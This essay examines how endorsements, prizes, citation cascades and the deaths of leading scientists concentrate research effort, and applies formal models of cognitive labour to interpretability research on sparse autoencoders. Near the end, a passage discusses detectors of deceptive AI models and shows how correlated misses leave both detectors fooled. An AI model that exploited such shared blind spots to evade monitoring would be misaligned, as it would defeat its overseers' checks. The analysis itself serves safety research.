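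Sparse autoencoders might have become popular almost regardless of what else happened, since OpenAI was working on them independently. But if a striking demonstration of simple steering vectors had appeared first, the same people might have spent 2024 improving those. Publication records cannot show which is right, because they cover only the one history that occurred, in which autoencoders became popular.

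Researchers disagree about how long an accidental lead lasts. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, researchers reversed the songs' popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed experiments that first presented inferior options as favourites, and argued in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such errors usually correct themselves. Some people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, which makes it more popular and persuades others to follow.

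This correction requires people who can recognise the better option. A listener can decide in three minutes whether they like a song, but it can take months to learn whether a research method works, and other people benefit only if the result is published. The main negative results on autoencoders took more than a year to appear, and a newcomer could have completed several short projects in that time.

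Salganik and Watts also describe a paradox in which popularity counts are useful to each person who sees them, but reveal less about quality as more people rely on them. They compare this to an information cascade. Citation totals have the same weakness. If a paper has 500 citations, many may come from authors who found it through the first 50.

### Reading lists from language models

Newcomers can now ask a language model what to read, and its answer could reinforce this pattern. Models learn from text that mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones, so they will probably suggest the famous ones more readily. If newcomers then cite those papers, later models will learn from text that mentions them even more. Human curators have different favourites, whereas people who all consult the same model are more like visitors to a single Music Lab world.

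Haque and Ginsparg raised a similar concern about automated recommendations in 2009. They noted that news sites and shops make money by directing people to popular items, but that a scholarly site may do its authors and readers a disservice by concentrating attention on fewer papers.

A model that favours highly cited papers is not necessarily at fault, since human authors favour them too, often for good reasons. To test whether a model favours them more than human authors do, a researcher can remove the references from recent papers, ask the model to supply them, and compare the citation counts of its suggestions with those of the original references. The comparison has to allow for the papers' age and exclude papers the model invented. Models that search the literature need a separate test, since their suggestions may depend on how the search engine ranks results.

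### When the order has reasons behind it

The NBER results suggest that the first entry on a reading list will attract extra readers even if the curator attaches no meaning to the order. Grouping papers by topic, as Nanda did in 2024, gives the list several first entries instead of one.

The effect of a paper's place on a reading list could be smaller than the NBER's 30 per cent, because a newcomer may spend weeks on the list and get well past the first entry, whereas an economist may give Monday's email a few minutes. It could also be larger, because the email is soon out of date, while a reading list can stay in use for years and give the same papers an advantage with each new reader.

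The comparison with random order is also limited, because the order of the NBER list gave economists no better reason to open the first paper than the tenth. A curator has usually read the papers and can explain which parts are worth the effort. Even on arXiv, competition for first place helped readers, because authors tended to rush to get their better papers listed first. Haque and Ginsparg reported that some users worried that a random order would lose this information. A recommended paper may deserve many of the citations it gains.

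Curators' written reasons might also make readers less likely to copy one another. Music Lab's visitors saw how many people had downloaded a song but not why. A reader who knows why a curator likes a paper can check the reason and disagree, although a well-written note might just be more persuasive.

Haque and Ginsparg recount a 1991 finding by Phillips and colleagues that research articles gained citations after coverage in a major newspaper. During a newspaper strike, journalists prepared stories that never reached the public, and the research they covered did not gain citations in the same way. The journalists had presumably chosen articles as well as usual, so the publicity itself seems to have made the difference.

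## Prizes, prestigious appointments and the deaths of leading scientists

The studies of tweets, lists and news coverage mostly measured what people read and cited. Prizes and deaths make it easier to study what people work on, because their dates are known and publication databases cover the years before and after. A prize is more prestigious and formal than a place on a reading list, but both show scientists that respected people think highly of someone's work.

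### Topics that win prizes

A prize might persuade scientists that a topic has a future, or that its best work is already done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

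They matched each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize. On six measures, the two groups had to show no significant difference in any of the ten years before the prize. For each year t after it, the researchers calculated

Δₜ = ln(Yₜ) − ln(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is, for example, the number of papers on the prizewinning topic and Ỹₜ is the average for its five matches. If the prizewinning topic produces 140 papers in a year and its matches average 100, Δ is about 0.336, which converts back to a lead of 40 per cent. After ten years, the leads were:

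| Measure | Lead of prizewinning topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) working on it | 47% |

The gap opened in the year after the prize, and after five years it had already reached 17 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. The winners probably contributed little to the growth. According to *Resting on Their Laureates*, a comparison of Nobel laureates in medicine with winners of another major award, the laureates' output fell sharply after the prize.

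Individual topics varied a lot around these averages. About 60 per cent of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, compared with about half expected by chance, so a prize was a poor guide to the future of any single topic.

Funding could also explain why prizewinning topics grew faster, so Jin and colleagues looked at 2,853 of them with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. These topics had no more NIH funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed roughly level afterwards, but they still grew faster. The result was the same when every matched topic also had to have NIH funding. NIH money is therefore an unlikely explanation, though companies, foundations or other governments could have spent more on prizewinning topics.

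### Whether committees see growth coming

Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. But in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Brian Uzzi said that the team had found no evidence that money drives science, and that "it is a prize that has that effect".

Committee members read papers, go to conferences and hear what their colleagues are excited about, so they may recognise a topic that is about to take off even when its publication record looks ordinary. The sudden growth after the prize is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because the researchers chose comparison topics that had grown at the same rate up to the prize year. Any hidden difference between the topics could therefore only show up afterwards.

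Later research gives this worry some support. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) compared over 23,000 prizewinners with scientists whose performance records were statistically equivalent up to the prize year. The winners' research was more innovative. For instance, it was more likely to combine existing ideas in new ways. Committees therefore seem to reward a quality that the usual measures miss, and that quality may also make a topic grow.

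Topics grew much more after prizes for recent work than after prizes for old work, while prize money made only a small difference. Uzzi's explanation is that a prize makes people think of a topic as a growth area, particularly if the work is new. But a new topic also has more unanswered questions, so it might have grown anyway. A better test would compare winners' topics with those of finalists for the same prize, since the judges presumably saw promise in both.

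In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found the opposite effect. They studied appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit organisation that gives selected American life scientists large research budgets and the title of investigator. After HHMI announced its appointments, other people's papers on closely related subjects lost citations compared with a control group. Scientists also left more of the work on these subjects to the new investigators and looked for opportunities elsewhere. Some scientists working on related subjects gained instead, depending on their social connections and on how new and how prestigious the area was.

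Both results could be right. Jin and colleagues counted all papers, including new ones, on fairly broad topics, whereas Reschke and colleagues followed existing papers very close to the winner's own. A prize might attract people to a subject while making the work closest to the winner's less appealing. HHMI's money may also deter rivals, because a newly appointed investigator can afford to run the obvious next experiments before they can.

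### Papers that came before the honour

Appointments to HHMI also allow a fairly direct test of the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognised scientists to get more credit for work of the same quality. An appointment brings a budget and attracts better students, which may improve an investigator's later papers, so extra citations to those papers would be weak evidence of the effect. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) therefore studied papers that investigators had published before their appointment, which the appointment could not have improved.

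They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won a prestigious early-career prize. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and list the two scientists in the same author position. Their citations also had to have followed nearly the same path until the year before the appointment. These conditions were so strict that the researchers found matches for only 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

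The size of the effect depended on how strictly the researchers matched papers. In a looser comparison of papers written after the appointment, which matched scientists by past success but ignored the journal, investigators' papers gained about 10 more citations each, or 12 per cent. Matching by journal as well reduced this advantage by more than a third. Studies that compare famous scientists with less famous ones, without comparing individual papers, probably exaggerate the effect of fame.

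Among papers published before the appointment, those at least two years old showed little or no gain, but those from the year before it received about three more citations than their partners in the following year. This advantage shrank slowly but lasted for the full ten years, adding up to about 24 extra citations in total. Their partners averaged 68, so the increase was about a third, enough to move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

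The gain was much smaller across papers of all ages. The working paper's averages imply that investigators' papers gained 39.6 citations between the year before the appointment and ten years after it, 11 per cent more than the 35.7 gained by their partners. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* puts the overall figure at 12 per cent. In the journal version, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) still call the boost small and brief.

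The researchers divided the papers from the final year in half in several ways. Their regressions imply these gains in citations per year:

| Papers divided by | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Less cited: 2.6 | More cited: 1.3 |
| Age of the paper's subject keywords | Newer: 2.3 | Older: 0.8 (not significant) |
| Earlier research that the paper cites | More from other fields: 3.5 | More from its own field: 0.9 (not significant) |
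| Investigator's previous citations | Fewer: 2.9 | More: 0.3 |
| Investigator's age | Younger: 5.2 | Older: 1.6 |

The honour helped most when readers had little else to judge the work by. This is the case for many interpretability papers, which are new, written by early-career researchers and released before peer review. An endorsement from a well-known researcher could therefore matter more for them than for a paper in a leading journal.

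The result for recent papers is also the most open to doubt. A paper less than a year or so old has few citations, so matching on citations is a poor control for its quality, and it may be the paper that convinced the committee to appoint its author. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the gain came from citations by the scientific elite, from which HHMI draws its judges. Almost nine tenths of the extra citations came from papers with no author from this elite. The gain could still have arisen because the judges picked better papers.

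Citations from papers on closely related subjects rose by about 20 per cent, and citations from other papers by about 10 per cent. This difference, which was only marginally significant, is a faint sign of an effect on research topics as well.

### After a leading scientist dies

Scientists' early deaths provide better evidence of cause and effect than prizes do, because committees choose prizewinners but nobody chooses which scientists die early. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

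Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life and used PubMed, a database of medical research, to find the papers most similar to it. PubMed's software compares keywords, titles and abstracts and ignores citations and co-authorship. The researchers treated each group of similar papers as a subfield. They found 72 papers related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. They then compared each subfield with others built the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Those papers had appeared in the same journal and year as the deceased star's paper and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

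The two sets of subfields followed similar trends until the star's death. Afterwards, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. These figures exclude the star's own papers. Former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the changes imply a rise of about 5 per cent in the total. Azoulay and colleagues' direct estimate was 5.2 per cent, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

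The extra papers were unusually successful. The researchers ranked each paper by its long-run citations among all papers from the same year:

| Citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
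| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth in papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by 14 per cent, while those that cited some did not increase. The newcomers also relied on more recent research. They rarely overturned the subfield's accepted views, so they seem to have added to the star's work more often than they refuted it.

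A star with a long illness could have prepared successors, but the pattern was similar after sudden deaths. The researchers could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had NIH grants, so they may have counted some foreign co-authors as outsiders. If those co-authors also published less after the star's death, the true increase among outsiders was larger than the estimate.

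### How a star deters outsiders

Few of these stars were in a position to keep outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders. Outsiders published 13 per cent more papers after the death of a star in the more highly cited half of the group. For the other half, the rise was 4 per cent and not statistically significant.

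The star's colleagues could still discourage outsiders from entering the subfield after the death. In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14 per cent if few or none of the star's co-authors had recently sat on grant panels, but did not rise if more had. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often when people in the subfield worked mainly with one another or shared a narrow set of ideas. This evidence is weaker, because several of these differences could be due to chance and such subfields may differ in other ways.

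Outsiders may also have had good reasons to stay away. If a brilliant scientist with a large laboratory is already working on a question, someone else may do more good elsewhere. But the largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum. People who stayed away because they thought the star left them little to add were probably judging by the star's past success.

Science as a whole did not clearly gain from the newcomers' arrival. They published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that control by a few people may help a new field build on shared methods. They decline to draw policy conclusions.

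### Differences from interpretability

These studies make it plausible that, in interpretability, an endorsement can lead people to change topics and a dominant researcher can unintentionally deter newcomers. The effects are probably not the same size as in the fields studied.

The star scientists who died had finished their degrees an average of more than 33 years before their deaths, and had spent much of that time building laboratories and training successors. Mechanistic interpretability is a young field, so its leading researchers have had much less time to build such networks, although Neel Nanda's is already large.

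Switching topics is also easier in interpretability. A biologist who enters a new subfield may need equipment, staff with different skills and a new grant, but an interpretability researcher can often start without any of these. This should make people quicker to follow a recommendation and less afraid of challenging a leading figure, because they lose only a few weeks if nobody is interested.

Interpretability moves quickly, which makes long-term effects harder to predict. The lead of prizewinning topics was still growing between the fifth and tenth years after the prize, and when a star scientist died, outsiders took about five years to make up for the decline in papers by the star's co-authors. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders only about a year and a half after the method's founding results. An endorsement in interpretability may have most of its effect within months,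 before anyone can test the method properly.

Prominent interpretability researchers also invite people into the field, so deterrence may affect which approaches newcomers choose more than how many people enter. A newcomer can easily try a method that no leading researcher has recommended, but may doubt that anyone will read the result or offer them a job because of it. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where people work alone or in very small groups, or in industrial research, and both are common in interpretability.

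DeepMind's cutback in sparse autoencoder research in March 2025 offers a rough way to look for the same pattern. Someone could count papers on the topic by the team's past co-authors and by everyone else, before and after the announcement. In the life sciences, collaborators published less after a leading scientist died, and outsiders published more. However, a scientist's death isn't evidence about whether a topic is promising, while DeepMind published its reasons for cutting back. If outsiders also wrote fewer papers, it might be because they found those reasons convincing.

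## When concentrated effort helps discovery and when it hurts

If endorsements can gather researchers around a topic, as prizes seem to, they could help or hurt the field. Philosophers and economists have mainly used simple mathematical models to study whether concentrating effort is beneficial. In several of these models, everyone makes a sensible choice given what they know, but the group still does worse than it could. The models can't show how often this happens in real science, but they help identify which facts about a field determine whether it should concentrate its effort or spread it out.

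### Sensible people in a badly run community

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with chemists in the 1780s choosing between the phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 one morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the numbers. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, they all abandon phlogiston as soon as they hear the result. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because nobody is left to work on an idea that still has almost an even chance of being right.

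Discovery can benefit when a few researchers keep working on a theory that looks much weaker than its rival. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, and most geologists eventually accepted it.

Kitcher accepts that scientists can believe one theory and work on another, but argues that this only makes sense within a group. A lone scientist who wants the truth has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false, but a member of a community may have one if everyone else is already working on the favoured theory. A newcomer reading a curator's list of recommended papers can easily mistake "this is the best method we have" for "you should work on this method".

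### A hundred researchers and two methods

Kitcher's main example is a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. He describes each method by a function that gives its chance of success when n people use it. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which method A is twice as promising as method B:

P_A(n) = 0.6(1 − e^(−n/30))

P_B(n) = 0.3(1 − e^(−n/30))

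The first few researchers raise a method's chances quickly and later ones add less and less. However many people use it, A never gets above 60 per cent or B above 30 per cent, because the method may simply be wrong for the problem. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B)

With 100 researchers, different splits give these results:

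| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 58% | 0% | 58% |
| 90 and 10 | 57% | 9% | 61% |
| 70 and 30 | 54% | 19% | 63% |
| 50 and 50 | 49% | 24% | 61% |
| 0 and 100 | 0% | 29% | 29% |

Moving 30 people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 4 percentage points, because A had more researchers than could usefully work on it. B's chance rises by 19 points, but its success only matters when A fails, so this adds about 9 points to the community's chance of success. The community ends up 5 points ahead, even though all 30 people moved to a method that everybody agrees is worse.

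The gain from splitting researchers depends heavily on whether the two methods tend to fail together. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one of them could succeed. The chances then add up, and the 70/30 split gives 73 per cent instead of 63. At the other extreme, B might work only in cases where A works too, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken idea. The split then gives 54 per cent, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Working on an alternative therefore helps only if it could succeed where the favourite fails.

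Whether to concentrate also depends on the number of researchers. With fewer than about 40 in this example, all of them should work on A, because each extra person still adds so much there. A field that was right to concentrate on one method when it was small may therefore need to spread out after it has tripled in size.

### How competition for credit spreads people out

Kitcher then argued that ambition can produce a better split of researchers between methods than a pure love of truth. Suppose the discoverer will win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A researcher's chance of the prize is then their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all 100 use A, each has a chance of about 0.6 per cent, while the first person to try B has about 1 per cent. Researchers keep switching to B until 78 use A and 22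 use B, because then nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then 62.5 per cent, almost the highest possible.

Individual choices can fail to spread researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything. Kitcher considered a case where a method's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose 40 people are enough for a method to reach its full potential. Someone who switches from method A to method B alone has almost no chance of success, so nobody moves. But if a group of 20 moves together, each member's chance of the prize rises from 0.6 to 0.75 per cent. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible, because a laboratory director can move a whole team at once.

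A prominent curator such as Neel Nanda can get dozens of applicants to try a neglected method in the same month, when it would not make sense for any of them to try it alone. The same endorsement wastes effort if plenty of people are already working on the method. A curator's effect therefore depends on how crowded a topic is at the time, as well as on how good it is.

Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close their rivals were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this priority rule by arguing that it helps to allocate researchers efficiently when a second success adds little. For example, society gains a great deal from learning a molecule's structure but hardly anything from learning it again. Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that a scheme that rewarded each programme for its expected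 value would also spread researchers across programmes, but the priority rule puts more of them on the most promising one because only the first to succeed is rewarded.

Real races are less extreme than this. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied more than 1,600 races to publish the structure of a protein (Kellogg Insight, 2025). The losers' papers got 21 per cent fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published. In a second study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argued that the projects with the most potential attract the most competitors, who rush to finish, so the most important work may also be done the least carefully.

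Romero's objection is more damaging to Strevens's argument. A first discovery makes later ones redundant only if it is true, and journals award priority without repeating the experiment. One large project that repeated published psychology experiments reproduced about 39 per cent of the results. Scientists at the company Amgen could reproduce the findings of only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer papers, and other researchers had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that held up. If early findings are this unreliable, the second team is doing valuable work for which it gets little credit.

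Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that the rule's effects depend on how news of a discovery spreads. In interpretability, much of that news travels through a few people's posts, so researchers may credit the discovery to whichever team those people mentioned first.

### How a cascade begins

In Kitcher's examples, everyone knows how promising each method is. Usually people have to guess, and they learn from what others choose, so an information cascade can begin after only two choices.

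Suppose methods A and B seem equally likely to be better, and researchers choose between them one at a time. Each researcher has private evidence, such as a quick experiment, that points to the better method two times out of three. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

The first researcher's experiment favours A, so she chooses A. The second researcher can infer her result, and since his own experiment also favours A, he chooses it too. The third researcher's experiment favours B, but she can infer that the first two favoured A, so she estimates the chance that A is better at two in three and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her experiment had shown, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, so a hundred people may end up using A because of two quick experiments.

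If B is better, the first two experiments will both be misleading one time in nine. When the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third chooses as if they were the first. Including these cases, the group settles on the wrong method 20 per cent of the time. If the 100 researchers had published their experiments and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. The mistake therefore comes from learning other people's choices without their evidence, not from listening to other people at all.

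Cascades are also fragile. Because so little evidence supports the consensus, one convincing public test can overturn it, even after hundreds of people have joined. The quick change in opinion about sparse autoencoders in early 2025 fits this pattern, but researchers could also have changed their minds after properly considering several new results.

In the example, people choose only once and never learn how well their method works. Researchers do learn, and that should correct many cascades if they test the method against alternatives.

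### Why sharing results can mislead a group

Sharing evidence as well as choices doesn't remove the danger entirely. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed this with a model developed by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a well-known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the two optimists, C and D, try the new one.

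Suppose the new treatment really is better, but C and D both have bad luck. Each gets a result that would occur 40 per cent of the time if it were better and 60 per cent if it were worse. All four learn of both results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results |
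|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone's belief is now below 0.5, so they all use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one, so they never go back to it. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have stayed at about 0.56. She would have tested the new treatment again and might have found the mistake.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers who start with random beliefs. In each round, they use the treatment they prefer, see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better. He compared a ring, where each person hears from two neighbours; a wheel, where one central person is also connected to everybody; and a complete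 network, where everyone hears from everyone.

Across 10,000 runs of each network, people in the ring found the better treatment most often and people in the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and networks with fewer connections tended to be slower but more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck affects only a few people, and the others keep testing. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, six people in a complete network were almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as six people in the most reliable network of that size.

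The wheel network, which resembles a field with one famous curator, did worse than the ring. But Zollman found that the number of connections explained the difference, not their concentration in one person. This counts slightly against blaming a field's mistakes on its central figures. However, everyone in his model reports results honestly and carries equal weight, whereas a famous researcher's results probably count for more.

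In later work, Zollman found that stubbornness could protect a group in the same way, since people with strong initial beliefs don't give up after two bad results. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree on anything. Disagreement helps if it is temporary. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that a community also suffers when it takes too long to accept a successful theory.

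### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tests Zollman's model across a much wider range of settings. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, so they were very hard to tell apart. Raising the new treatment's success rate to 51 per cent cut the ring's advantage in a group of six to about 2 percentage points, and at 53 per cent the advantage was effectively zero. Larger groups and larger samples also shrank it.

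Even where the less connected network remained slightly more reliable, it could be much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

The result can even reverse if people sometimes try the treatment they think is worse, or if some of them are biased and want to mislead the rest. Well-connected groups then do better. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against using such models to recommend less communication. A community can get the same protection by collecting more data or by testing options it doesn't currently favour.

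The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication has also become doubtful. A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, but doctors blamed acid for decades. Zollman and others attributed this to a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria because his staining method could not reveal them. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that scientists had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had failed to reproduce findings that particular bacteria caused ulcers, and surgery to reduce acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other examples of such harm will be hard to find.

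Interpretability partly fits the narrow range of conditions in which less communication helps, since often only a handful of teams work on one question and similar autoencoders are hard to tell apart. But the researchers in Zollman's model always know how well the old treatment works, whereas many autoencoder teams in 2024 did not know how well simple methods worked. The field could have learned this without reducing communication if someone had tested those methods earlier.

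A different model supports variety more strongly. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) treated a research topic as a landscape. Each location is a combination of question, technique and background theory, and its height is the importance of what a scientist could learn there. Some simulated scientists ignore everyone else as they climb. Followers prefer places that others have already explored, and mavericks avoid them.

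In Weisberg and Muldoon's basic model, groups of followers did worse than groups of loners, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, because they had better discoveries to follow. This is encouraging for a field with many newcomers, who may have good reasons to follow others as long as somebody is exploring. However, the model leaves out money and prestige, so it doesn't account for mavericks' need to find jobs.

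### What large collections of papers show

Field data on concentration come mostly from studies of publications. The most relevant is *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, by Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019). They collected 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how drugs affect genes, such as that a certain chemical reduces a certain gene's activity. The articles contained 60,159 findings in support of the claims and 4,253 against. They then checked the claims against LINCS L1000, a large programme that used one automated procedure to measure the effects of thousands of drugs on genes, so the test did not depend on the laboratories that had made the claims.

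The 2018 preprint *Centralized 'big science' communities more likely generate non-replicable results* reports that claims from a single paper agreed with the automated results 19 per cent more often than chance would predict, while claims with wide support in the literature did so 45 per cent more often. These percentages measure improvement over chance, not the share of claims that held up. Agreement between papers is therefore informative, but claims were less likely to hold up when the papers behind them shared authors and used similar methods than when independent teams had reached them in different ways.

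Danchev told eLife, the journal that published the study, that science policy should therefore promote "decentralised and non-repeated collaboration". The data don't quite establish that, because independent laboratories may choose to study strong, general effects, which would hold up whoever studied them. A mismatch also isn't always an error, since a drug can affect a gene in one kind of cell and not in another. Finally, most of the claims appeared in only one paper, so the comparison of communities is based on a small part of the collection.

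The finding still matters for how to read several interpretability papers that agree. Ten papers by people with the same mentor, code library and open model are likely to share any mistakes that come from those sources. If the library handles one component of a model wrongly, all ten papers will reproduce the error.

In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans studied the effects of a field's size, using about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. As the number of papers published each year grew, citations became more concentrated on already famous papers, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the subject produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. New papers also became less likely to displace older work.

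Chu and Evans suggest that readers facing too many papers have no time to understand a really new idea, so they fall back on well-known work. This would explain why people need curators, and why curation could make things worse if the curators fall back on the same work. But citations are an imperfect measure of progress, and mature subjects may have both more papers and fewer fundamental discoveries left to make. Mechanistic interpretability is also far smaller than the subjects where the effect was strongest, although its researchers must keep up with machine learning as a whole.

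AI tools may narrow research in another way. In a 2026 study of 41.3 million natural science papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues, again including Evans, trained a language model to recognise those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and scientists who followed up the same work engaged with each other 22 per cent less. A plausible reason is that AI helps most where data are already plentiful, so scientists gather there.

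The productivity figures are weak evidence of how AI affects a particular scientist, because ambitious and well-funded people probably adopted it first. The narrowing is modest, and it concerns sciences that apply AI rather than research on AI itself. Most of these papers predate agents that can plan and run experiments. Such agents could broaden interpretability research by making unfashionable ideas easy to test, or narrow it if everyone's agent proposes the same project.

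Evans is an author of all three studies, which all use his general approach of inferring how science works from very large databases. By the standard of the first study, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

### The case for concentration in interpretability

Researchers who want to make AI safe have good reasons to concentrate on the same few methods. The most obvious is that they can share tools. It makes little sense for 20 teams to each write and maintain their own library or train their own large set of autoencoders. Shared tools also make a method easier to criticise, as Gemma Scope did for autoencoders.

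Newcomers learn faster when a field has a standard set of techniques, with tutorials, worked examples and people who can answer questions. Some projects also need many people working on the same method. Putting a monitor into a commercial AI system requires researchers who understand the method, engineers who can run it cheaply and enough evidence to persuade a company to pay for it. If thirty researchers are split evenly across ten promising methods, none of those methods might ever get that far.

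Short timelines strengthen the argument for concentration. In the example with methods A and B, halving the time has much the same effect as halving the number of researchers. With 50 researchers, the best split improves on putting everyone on A by less than half a percentage point. With a third of the time, working on B gains nothing. Someone who expects powerful AI within a couple of years can therefore reasonably want more concentration than someone who expects it in twenty, even if they agree about every method's prospects. AI agents that do research weaken the argument, because they add to the effective number of researchers.

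### The case for keeping alternatives

The calculation changes if researchers can't tell whether a method has worked. Kitcher assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer, but interpretability researchers have no list of a model's concepts to check theirs against. If they all work on method A, they may therefore get a wrong answer and believe it. A second method is useful even when the first seems to have succeeded, because disagreement between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

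This matters most when a company relies on interpretability to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models. If their misses are unrelated, both fail on only 1 per cent. If nine out of ten models that fool the first also fool the second, both fail on 9 per cent, and the second detector raises confidence while catching very few additional models. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying could easily overlap this much. Strevens's defence of the priority rule doesn't fit this case, because the second success may be worth almost as much as the first.

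Neglecting alternatives also does harm that nobody notices at the time. In 2023, a curator looking for alternatives to autoencoders could have asked a single MATS scholar to compare autoencoders with difference in means.

How much to concentrate also depends on what it costs to be wrong. Kitcher gives a rule for two rival theories when a community has enough people to develop both properly. It should divide its effort if

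p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, and having everyone work on the false one is worth −u₁. Settling the question after dividing the work is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Suppose p = 0.5, u₁ = 100 and u₂ = 60. If the theories' chances are 55 and 45 per cent, the left side is 30 and the right side is 10, so the community should divide its work. If the chances are 80 and 20 per cent, the left side is still 30 but the right side is 60, so the community should concentrate on the more probable theory.

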